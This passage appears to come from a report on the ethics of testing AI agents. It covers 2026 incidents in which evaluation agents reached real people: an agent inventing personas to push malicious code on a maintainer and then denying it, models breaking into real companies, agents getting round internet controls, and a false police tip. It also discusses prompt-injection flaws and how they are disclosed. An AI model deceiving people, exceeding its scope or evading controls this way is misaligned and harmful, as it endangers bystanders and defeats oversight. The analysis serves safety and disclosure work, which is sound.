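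The new instruction was also a weak safeguard, because it depended on the agents following it. Taking away their accounts might not have been enough either, because, as Willison pointed out, an agent with a web browser could register for another email service. The organisers could instead have limited which websites the agents could use and had a person approve each message. The drafts would still have shown that the agents made things up. For tasks that need replies from outsiders, the organisers could have recruited charities and venues willing to correspond with an AI.

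### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In Zurich and AI Village, the organisers at least knew their agents would contact people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, intended its agents to attack only a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* explains how some of the agents ended up targeting strangers.

In July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, imitation networks for practising attacks. Agents had to break in and find a hidden piece of data, and the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems, but it had deliberately given them internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block help with hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

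In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other two came from one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the agent used an access credential that another agent had left in public and made attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports no evidence that anyone else's system came across the code.

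In the most serious case, an agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and used invented identities to vouch for the change and press a maintainer to approve it. It also sent messages intended to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. When someone warned publicly that the change was malware, the agent denied it and used one of the invented identities to support the denial.

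The maintainer refused the change. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*, a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring alerted the institute's security staff to data leaving through Tor, the anonymity network, and within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. No system was monitoring the evaluation for contact with outsiders, so the agents had up to three days to approach people before anyone intervened.

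The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, which may be correct if harm means stolen data or infected computers. But a maintainer had to examine hostile code and fend off fake personas. Linux maintainers objected to much the same treatment from the University of Minnesota, whose researchers had at least written the patches themselves and stopped the process before anyone applied them.

### The causes the institute named and the changes it made

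The institute concluded that the agents had acted this way to complete the task, and it identified several contributing causes:

- The agents kept looking for new routes when the intended one failed. Nobody had told them to deceive people.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible without going beyond its scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed.
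- The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed for the evaluation.
- It had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

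Afterwards the institute began adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and it now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users they had interacted with, and it contacted other affected parties.

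These are sensible changes, and the first would probably have prevented most of the incident. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It could instead have offered an approved collection of tools, or allowed downloads while blocking messages, new accounts and uploads. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. This is easy to say in hindsight, but the institute had a recent warning. On 21 July, four days before the institute's runs began, OpenAI announced that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had broken into another company.

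### Accidental connections and escapes at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

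In four of these runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially contact had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Irregular's environment also connected OpenAI's models to the internet by mistake, and one of them attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target.

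OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents under evaluation at the company got around its controls on internet access through software it used to install packages. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. They resumed the evaluations after repairs, and agents then obtained credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face and took over part of an application that another company's customer was running. Evaluation agents had also reached volunteers through the posts on public wikis described earlier.

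| Evaluator | How agents reached outsiders | How the evaluator found out |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | It gave them internet access on purpose | A security alert about unusual traffic |
| Anthropic | A test environment was connected by mistake | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI | They got around the company's controls | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion |

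Evaluators relied on models to stop if they encountered the real world, and this precaution turned out to be weak. In July Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too confident, because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. When researchers replayed one case with more of this evidence, Mythos 5 changed its behaviour very little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's mistaken statement that there was no internet access may still have contributed to the attacks by removing a reason for caution, much as the Zurich team's false claim of consent did.

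Evaluators had also assumed that an agent would give up on a task it could not do. The evaluation that led to the break-in had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. An impossible task can be a good test of persistence, but the evaluator needs to give the agent an acceptable way to stop.

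Milder cases occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude got around access restrictions on real websites, ran commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form, and that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case that became public, Philadelphia police did not learn for two months that a tip on their site was false. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, which protects them but makes it hard for outsiders to check that judgment.

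### Whether spillover makes an evaluation human-subjects research

The maintainer whom the AISI agent targeted was not a research participant. The institute was studying models, so nobody there had designed a study of software maintainers, applied for a waiver of consent or planned a debriefing. The Zurich team's safeguards were inadequate, but they included an ethics committee's advice, a plan for disclosure and people reading the comments. The institute had none of these safeguards in place when its agents tried to deceive people, because it had not expected them to contact anyone.

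The Common Rule does not bind a British government body, but its definition of a human subject is still a useful test. As in the flight-booking example, a literal reading would exclude the evaluation, because the institute did not set out to obtain information about any living person. This would be true even if someone had predicted that an agent might write to a stranger, because a foreseeable risk to bystanders does not make them subjects.

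An experiment that did not need ethics review at the start may need it once the agent has contacted people. The record of the run then includes real people's replies, which investigators read to find out what happened. If researchers go on to study which of the agent's messages persuaded people, they are using information about individuals that they obtained by communicating with them. The agent wrote the messages, but the researchers started it and gave it a goal. Nobody excused the Zurich team on the grounds that a model had written its comments. Researchers who want to analyse how people responded in such an incident should therefore get an ethics review first, and should ask those people for permission where they can.

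Unlike these experiments, investigating an incident to stop it and warn people is something investigators owe to those affected, so it should not have to wait for an ethics committee.

A rule about subjects is therefore a poor way to protect bystanders in advance. *The Menlo Report*'s question about the potential to harm people works better, since an agent with hacking instructions, open internet access and no cyber classifiers plainly has that potential. Sen and colleagues' proposed framework for online research also has a gap. They define a social challenge study as one that deliberately introduces risks to participants or communities. This definition fits the Reddit experiment well but excludes the AISI evaluation, which put outsiders at risk unintentionally.

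The rules for medical challenge trials, described earlier, are more helpful because they protect bystanders whether or not anyone means to expose them. An evaluator can apply those rules without treating every internet user as a research subject.

Ethics review should depend on what the agent can do and what it is told to do. Almost any agent might affect somebody, but if boards had to review every test in which an agent loads a public web page, they would have no time for riskier studies. An agent that can only read pages on an approved list is unlikely to hurt a stranger. One that can create accounts and send messages needs closer attention, and one told to break into something needs the most.

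What evaluators can be expected to foresee also changes over time. Before the summer of 2026, an evaluator could reasonably have been surprised that an agent would invent several people to deceive a maintainer. After these reports, an evaluator who gives a similar agent unmonitored internet access knowingly exposes strangers to that risk. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) accepts that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

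### The case for realistic tests

Evaluators have a serious reason to make their tests realistic. An attacker can use the whole internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do and miss how it behaves. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. If AISI had not discovered this behaviour, the public might have been the first to encounter it, with nobody ready to stop it.

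In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the institute's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying "You just don't test without monitoring." He said that the incidents at AISI, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents.

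Martin has the better argument about the people at risk. The institute would have lost very little scientific value by monitoring, because the evaluators could have recorded the agent's first attempt to deceive someone and stopped the message before it arrived. Being able to observe the danger also doesn't help much if nobody is looking. AISI noticed its incident because one agent used an anonymity network, and Anthropic's incidents went undetected for months.

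The institute's own follow-up shows how much researchers can learn without involving outsiders. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often carried out the attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic simulated its own case and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for two newer models. Neither team could have responsibly run such comparisons on real maintainers.

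But a limitation of the simulations supports Hobbhahn's side. In Anthropic's tests of the two newer models, every harmful action came after the model had correctly stated that its environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about what the results implied for real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 had often given invalid reasons for concluding that people were simulated.

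To reduce this uncertainty, evaluators could pay experienced maintainers to run software projects created for the test. The maintainers would know that some contributions might come from hostile agents, but not which ones. They would respond as real people do, over a network that blocked everything except messages to them, and an evaluator could stop the run if an agent became abusive. Telling the maintainers in advance would still let the institute study what the agents do, which was its aim, though it would make the test a poor measure of how often ordinary maintainers are fooled.

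## Reporting failures to vendors and telling the people affected

Once researchers know how an agent fails, they need to tell the provider, which has to repair the fault, and anyone whose accounts or time the study affected, in case they have to check for damage. Security researchers have well-established customs for reporting a flaw to the provider, which they call the vendor. These customs hardly mention the people affected, so a research team can follow them carefully and never contact anyone whose computer it used.

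### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. The researcher sends the provider a private report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and sets a date for publication.
2. The provider acknowledges the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and judges how serious it is.
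3. The provider repairs the product and tells customers to install the new version.
4. If the date approaches without a repair, the two sides may agree on an extension.
5. The researcher publishes once a repair is available or time has run out.

Researchers commonly give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows this practice. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits up to 30 more days so that users can install it. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally publishes after 45 days.

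The deadline is a compromise between publishing immediately, which could let criminals use a flaw before anyone has repaired it, and always waiting for permission, which could let a provider ignore the flaw indefinitely while its customers remain exposed. It works well when the provider reads the reports it receives, can repair the flaw by itself, and can get the repair to its users.

The flaw in ClawHub's download counts met all three conditions, and the maintainers fixed it within a day of Silverfort's report. It came from a single function that accepted requests from anyone, although only the marketplace's own software should have been able to use it. The maintainers owned that code and ran it on their own servers, so one change protected everyone without users having to install anything.

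### The reports that Cline did not answer

Cline is a coding agent that had reached 5 million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone with a GitHub account could post on the project's page. The security researcher Adnan Khan realised that this agent might treat text in a report as an instruction and run an attacker's code. The attacker could then steal the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions, and send malicious software to Cline's users.

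Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists his attempts to report a vulnerability to Cline. He sent a private report through GitHub and an email on 1 January, another email on 8 January, a message to the chief executive on 18 January, and a last email on 7 February, which produced only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after the first report, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes.

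Cline had apparently failed to respond to a security report before. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes a different flaw, which the security firm reported in August 2025 and published 83 days later. Mindgard told Cyber Security News that Cline did not respond to repeated attempts to coordinate.

Khan published well before 90 days had passed, but he had good reasons. Nobody had answered him in more than five weeks, and the repair was evidently quick. Cline's release system had also failed several times between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested someone was already attacking it. His decision to publish the whole method at once is harder to defend. He could have first published a short warning that named the product and advised users to turn off automatic updates, then added the details after the repair. The warning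 would still have given skilled attackers a hint, but it would have given less skilled ones much less to copy.

Khan's article did not cause the theft that followed. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted post showing that someone had attacked Cline's project on 28 January, 12 days before the article appeared. Khan had tested the flaw on his own copy of the project, which kept Cline's users out of the experiment. But the copy was public, and anyone could read his test messages from 2 January. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there. Making the copy private would have taken almost no effort and would have prevented this.

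Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February but deleted the wrong one for npm, the JavaScript registry. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that the company checked a management page, saw no active credentials, and assumed the job was done. The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he forwarded it to Cline. The company replied that it had replaced everything and that users did not need to do anything.

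On 17 February someone used the remaining credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours, and StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, recorded about 4,000 downloads. The only change from the genuine version was that it also installed OpenClaw.

Cline described this as harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That understates the risk, because OpenClaw can reach much of a computer and many people have failed to set it up safely. Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. If so, this was another live attack with a benign payload, and again nobody asked the strangers who downloaded it for their consent.

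Cline eventually told its users, in a post-mortem, how to check for the affected version and remove OpenClaw. Users had to remove OpenClaw separately because updating Cline left it in place. The company presumably could not contact everyone who had downloaded the tool, since npm does not require people to identify themselves. Anyone who missed the notice may therefore still have an agent they never asked for.

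### A flaw that ten providers answered differently

Cline could have fixed its flaw in half an hour on 1 January. Many agent failures have no such fix because they arise from how a model, an agent and a marketplace work together. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied one of these failures, which they call HalluSquatting, in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. A user asks an agent to fetch a software project or a skill by name, and the model invents an address for it. An attacker who has registered that address can then supply hostile instructions, as someone could have done with the invented package name that Eriksen claimed.

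OpenClaw mistakenly asked for an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 different skills. Four models made a total of 40 attempts to install the second most popular skill on ClawHub and never chose the right one.

Spira and colleagues obtained ethics approval before they started. They registered some of the wrong names on ClawHub but published copies of the genuine skills under them, so anyone who installed one would get the functions they expected. They added hostile instructions only on their own test machine. They later removed the copies from the marketplace and kept the attack skill out of their published materials. This was much safer than either of the earlier attacks on ClawHub, and they still learned how often the attack would work.

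They also told most of the providers before publishing the paper in July 2026. The replies varied widely:

| Provider | Part in the failure | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosts software projects | Not a security risk in GitHub; people may register unused names (4 February) |
| Cline | Makes a coding agent | Would consider warnings or other protections (4 March) |
| Cursor | Makes a coding agent | Ineligible for a bounty, which excludes this kind of prompt injection (23 March) |
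| Google | Makes models and a coding agent | Opened a bug for the product team to assess (22 April) |
| OpenAI | Makes models | Out of scope without a further effect on security (6 May) |
| OpenClaw | Makes an assistant | Out of scope, because the user had chosen to install the skill (6 May) |
| Anthropic | Makes models | Excluded; suggested another address, which had not replied (7 May) |
| xAI | Makes models | Suggested its safety team, which accepted the report for evaluation (7 and 19 May) |
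| ClawHub | Runs the marketplace | Agreed that wrong names were a risk and was considering reserving some (16 May) |
| NanoClaw | Makes an assistant | Expected behaviour, since the agent is isolated from the rest of the computer (23 May) |

Several of these replies are reasonable on their own. GitHub cannot easily forbid people to use an available name, and a company that declines to pay a bounty may still improve its product. But these replies don't help a user who installs the wrong skill, because each company considers some other part of the system responsible. OpenClaw closed the report, while its own marketplace, ClawHub, began looking for ways to reduce the risk.

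Researchers contacting this many providers can easily miss one. The July paper still lists the maker of Windsurf, a coding agent, among the companies the team intended to inform. The attack had worked on Windsurf in 13 of 20 attempts, the highest rate for any of the coding agents. Providers also fix flaws at different speeds, so attackers can learn from one company's announcement how to exploit another's product. Hyrax's *GitSpawn* reports a similar problem with eight flaws that Manifold Security disclosed in seven coding agents, four of which still had no fix.

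Another weakness of the paper is that it lists many of the invented names, although Spira and colleagues had by then removed their harmless copies. If ClawHub releases a name when its owner deletes the skill, an attacker could pick a name from the paper and register it. The team could have left the copies in place until the marketplace had reserved the names.

### Failures that come and go

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, which makes a report harder to check. One version of the HalluSquatting attack worked on Cursor in 4 of 20 attempts. If the true rate is 20%, a provider that tried the attack five times would have about a one in three chance of never seeing it work, and might then reasonably conclude that the researcher was mistaken.

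Confirming a repair is even harder. To be 95% confident that a failure now happens in fewer than 1% of runs, a provider needs about 300 runs in a row without that failure. A useful report therefore gives the numbers of attempts and failures, the model, and the agent's version and settings.

A fix may also cover only part of the problem. Spira and colleagues compared two versions of Cursor's command-line agent, both running the same model. The older version invented an address in 65% to 75% of runs. The newer one usually searched the web first, and its rate fell to 5.6% when a user asked it to copy a project, but was 90% when the user asked it to print the command for copying the same project. A provider could sincerely announce that it had fixed the problem for copying requests while users who asked for the command were still exposed.

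Deadlines suit this kind of failure poorly. After 90 days there may be only a partial fix, with no prospect of a complete one. Publishing the attack then gives attackers a method that will keep working, but keeping it secret leaves users unable to protect themselves. It is probably best to publish the failure rate and what users can do to protect themselves, but withhold the exact text of the attack. Spira and colleagues did something close to this, apart from the names.

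Users' options depend on their settings. NanoClaw's maker replied that the attack could not get out of the container its agent runs in. The container protects the rest of the computer, but not the data the user has given the agent. Someone who runs another agent directly on a personal laptop would face a much greater risk from the same skill. An advisory for agents therefore has to explain which permissions and settings matter, because installing the latest version may not be enough.

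### Telling the people a study has affected

A repair protects people from future attacks but does not help those who have already run a researcher's code or answered a researcher's agent. Silverfort reported promptly to ClawHub, for example, but people who had installed Silverfort's Outlook skill would not have learned from that report that Silverfort had received their usernames. Spira and colleagues' experiment was gentler, but their ethics section doesn't mention notifying strangers who might have installed a copied skill. Anyone who did would still have the copy and might never receive the original author's updates.

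Data breach laws require some of these disclosures. Under the GDPR, an organisation that loses control of personal data must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours. It must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A security company or university whose file of usernames leaked might have to comply. But these laws concern data that an organisation holds and fails to protect, and do not generally require researchers to tell people that they took part in an experiment.

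The 90-day convention is a poor guide to when researchers should tell the people affected. A provider may need weeks to repair a product, but someone whose password has leaked should change it the same day. Researchers who worry that an early notice will reveal the flaw to attackers can usually tell a person what happened on their computer and what to do about it without explaining how the attack worked.

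### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was using Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not forbidden submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

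Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police then searched the site's records and found that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

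Anthropic's judgment that such cases had minimal impact was probably right for this tip. But the company could not have known that from its own records, which covered what the model sent but not what the police did with it. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist, or questioned people who lived on that street. The recipient often has the only evidence of whether an agent's message did harm, so researchers should notify the recipient before deciding that it did none.

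Anthropic had less reason to contact the victim's family. Nobody had acted on the tip, and hearing about it might only have upset the family. The police knew them and the state of the investigation, so they were better placed to decide whether to tell them. A duty to notify people does not mean that researchers should write to everyone connected to the case.

Most of the delay in reporting such cases seems to come from not noticing the failure. Anthropic's earlier break-ins, described in the previous section, are an example. Anthropic said it began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it notified the affected companies the following Monday. That took only four days, but the earliest of those incidents dated from April. The first search also missed some records, so Anthropic did not find a break-in from January until August.

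Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. An alarm that went off whenever a test agent sent something to an outside address would take far less work, and the company could warn the recipient within hours.

Some people are hard to reach even when researchers know who they are. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the organisations when it published its account of the first three incidents. Withholding the names spared the organisations embarrassment, but also meant the one Anthropic had not reached could not recognise itself in the account.

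### Reaching people whose names the researcher should not hold

Researchers who avoid recording names, to protect people's privacy, still have several ways to reach them, though none works for everyone.

The simplest way to tell the people affected is to put the notice in the test itself. O'Reilly's skill and Tschacher's misspelled packages both displayed a message as soon as they had run, so neither researcher needed anyone's email address. This works less well when an agent runs the code, because the agent may be the only one to read the message. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents often left things out of their reports, so researchers cannot rely on an agent to pass on a warning.

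Researchers can also ask an organisation that can already contact the affected people to notify them. UK AISI did this with GitHub, which it told about the incident before the public announcement. GitHub could reach the affected users without giving the institute anyone's private email address. The researchers who took over the Torpig botnet similarly reached victims through banks.

A marketplace could notify the people who installed a test skill if it kept a record of installations. Ideally the researchers would arrange this beforehand, because the marketplace can't reconstruct the record afterwards. People are also more likely to trust a message from a service they use. An unexpected email from a stranger saying "your agent ran our code" looks like a scam, so it should not ask anyone to open an attachment or enter a password.

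If no organisation can help, the test could save a file on each participant's computer with a random code and a short explanation. The researchers would store only the code and the result. Anyone who found the file could enter the code on the study's website, see what the test had recorded and ask for its deletion without giving a name. The researchers would never learn who had taken part, so they could not contact people who did not notice the file. This method therefore suits only tests with very small risks.

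For a riskier study, someone outside the team could hold the contact details, separately from the results. Medical researchers sometimes use an intermediary like this, who can match patients to coded records when the researchers cannot. The intermediary would write to people if something went wrong and delete the list on an agreed date. But as the Tor case showed, a court can demand the list while it exists, so this would be a bad choice for people who could go to prison if identified.

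A public notice is the last resort. It should give the dates, the name and version of whatever people installed, and a way to check for it, as Cline's did. Researchers should not assume a notice has reached everyone affected.

### Proposals for reporting and for safe harbours

Researchers have also asked for protection for themselves. Someone who tests a company's agent usually breaks its terms of service, and may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments:

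- A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers followed established practice for disclosing flaws.
- A *technical safe harbour* would protect the same research from account suspensions.

The most important condition was that the company must not have sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wrote that Meta and Anthropic had kept that discretion. A researcher who embarrassed either company would therefore have depended on its goodwill.

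The technical commitment matters because a blocked account can halt research. OpenAI blocked an account during Jha and colleagues' trial run, and a team without a university behind it might have had to abandon the project. But a company cannot immediately tell whether an account sending dangerous requests belongs to a researcher, so some suspensions are inevitable. A quick appeal to someone independent would be a sensible compromise.

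*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of engagement for researchers. It also calls for providers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and for a shared centre to pass each report to every company that might be affected.

These proposals would have helped Spira and colleagues considerably. The form has fields for how common a flaw is and whom it affects, and a report about an unreliable agent needs both details. A shared centre could have sent one report to all the providers, including Windsurf's. It could also have noticed that each expected someone else to act, though it could not have forced any of them to accept responsibility.

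Current bounty programmes have a narrower scope. The replies to Spira and colleagues show that several exclude harmful model output, invented names or some kinds of prompt injection, although some companies accept such reports elsewhere. These exclusions can affect a researcher's legal position as well as payment, because companies often limit their promise not to sue to research within the programme's scope. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, responded in January 2026 by publishing a safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised.

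### Whom the law and the safe harbours protect

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must design the work to avoid harm to individuals and the public, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort a company does not qualify.

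The policy is useful to researchers, but it binds neither state prosecutors nor private plaintiffs. It also refers to security flaws, and many agent failures don't clearly qualify. For instance, a researcher who studies why an agent sends false tips is examining bad decisions by a program that nobody has attacked.

The requirement to avoid harm gives users some protection and is stricter than any custom on disclosure. But it does not mention consent or require the researcher to tell anyone afterwards. Silverfort might well satisfy it, since its code did no damage and its findings made the marketplace safer.

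Safe harbours protect users even less, because they are promises from a provider to a researcher. ClawHub could agree not to take action over a test skill, but it could not waive the rights of the people who installed the skill. The legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed depends on following established disclosure practice, so a researcher could report a flaw promptly, wait 90 days and qualify for protection without telling any users.

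Providers could close much of this gap by attaching conditions to the protection. Many disclosure policies already ask researchers to use their own accounts and to stop if they find somebody else's data. A policy for agents could also require researchers who reach a stranger's agent to report it at once and help the provider notify the user. Researchers would have little reason to object, since they already owe this to the people involved.

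## What conferences require and what papers report

Academic conferences can also hold researchers to conditions, because researchers want to publish there. In computer security, the leading conferences matter about as much as journals do in other fields. In 2026 the main ones all told authors to consider ethics, but they differed widely in what they asked for.

### The rules in 2026

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared six security conferences' calls for papers, in which organisers tell authors what to submit. In the table, "conditional" means the organisers encourage an item or require it only from some papers, and a dash means Happe and Cito list no such rule.

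| | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
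| Possible misuse | Conditional | – | – | Conditional | – | – |
| Review-board information | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| Disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional | Conditional | – |
| May reject papers that fall short | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EuroS&P and AsiaCCS provide only a sentence or two about ethics. From this, authors learn that the committee may reject a paper on ethical grounds, but not what the committee requires. The other four conferences refer authors to *The Menlo Report*, directly or indirectly. The Department of Homeland Security has since archived that report without replacing it, as Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*.

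### One page for USENIX Security

USENIX, the association that runs the USENIX Security Symposium, has the most detailed rules, and CCS refers its own authors to them. Every paper must have an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". The organisers may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Unless authors can justify another approach, they have to cover five things:

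1. everyone the research might affect, including companies, society and the research team itself;
2. how the experiment may have affected each of them, and how publication may affect them;
3. the possible harms, which include violating a right such as informed consent even if nobody suffers a tangible loss;
4. what the authors did to reduce those harms, and which harms remain;
5. why they decided to do the research, and why they decided to publish it.

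Because of the third item, a researcher whose harmless code ran on strangers' computers could not simply reply that it did no damage.

USENIX has further rules for experiments on live systems without informed consent. Researchers must analyse the risks to the service and its ordinary users and look for other methods, even harder ones. They should also consider a smaller experiment. The paper must justify the method and explain why any remaining risk was unavoidable, and it is not enough to say that someone else has done something similar. Silverfort would have struggled to meet these conditions, since O'Reilly had already shown that people would install a hostile skill.

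Approval from a review board doesn't replace this analysis, because USENIX doesn't expect boards to understand security research well. USENIX expects researchers to report a flaw to those responsible as soon as they discover it, unless they can show that waiting is better for the people at risk. If a study causes unexpected harm, the researchers should describe the harm and what they did about it. But USENIX considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others could avoid it.

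### What papers reported before the new rules

In 2024, none of the four leading security conferences required papers to discuss ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from those conferences and found no ethics discussion in 839 of them (73%). Many of the 839 contained proofs or new system designs and probably had few ethical issues to discuss.

The difference between kinds of study is more worrying. Of the 116 papers involving human subjects, 102 (about 88%) discussed ethics, but only about one in five of the rest did. Authors evidently thought about ethics much less often when they were studying software that people depend on.

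*Understanding the Ethical Frameworks of Internet Measurement Studies* (2023), by Pauley and McDaniel, had already covered a much smaller sample in more detail. Pauley and McDaniel chose ten papers from the previous five years, all from conferences that mentioned ethics in their calls for papers, to find out what protections reviewers had accepted in place of users' consent. For each paper they recorded whom the researchers had meant to study, whose data they collected by accident, how they anonymised the data, and whether the study could affect anyone. They also read the conferences' calls and found little agreement among them.

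Seven of the ten papers studied programs that scan the internet. These papers generally treated ordinary users' traffic as an unavoidable by-product, and one that collected such data had no ethics section. The three papers that deliberately studied users all discussed ethics, and two explained how they stored and protected the data. All ten anonymised their published results to some degree.

One of the ten resembles the marketplace experiments with agents. In that study, researchers published software packages under misspelled names and counted how many people downloaded them. They made sure the packages would not directly harm anyone's system, acknowledged developers would probably be confused and frustrated, and deleted everything afterwards.

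Pauley and McDaniel cite an official US interpretation that a bot is not a human subject, but they warn that a bot's data may include people's personal information. This concern applies to AI agents, whose replies may contain details about their users.

Ten accepted papers can show what some reviewers allowed but not what they refused. Pauley and McDaniel therefore proposed that conferences publish anonymised accounts of papers they reject on ethical grounds.

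### An audit of 54 attack agents

Happe and Cito adapted this method for papers that present AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can use such agents to test their own defences, but anyone who obtains one can use it against people who never agreed to be tested.

Happe and Cito looked for papers whose main contribution was an agent that chose and carried out attacks itself. They excluded papers that only tested models or generated attack code. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. They found 19 more among 186 papers that cited two early works in the field. They then checked the 54 papers, dated 2023 to 2026, on eleven points drawn from *The Menlo Report* and the conference rules.

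| What the audit looked for | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
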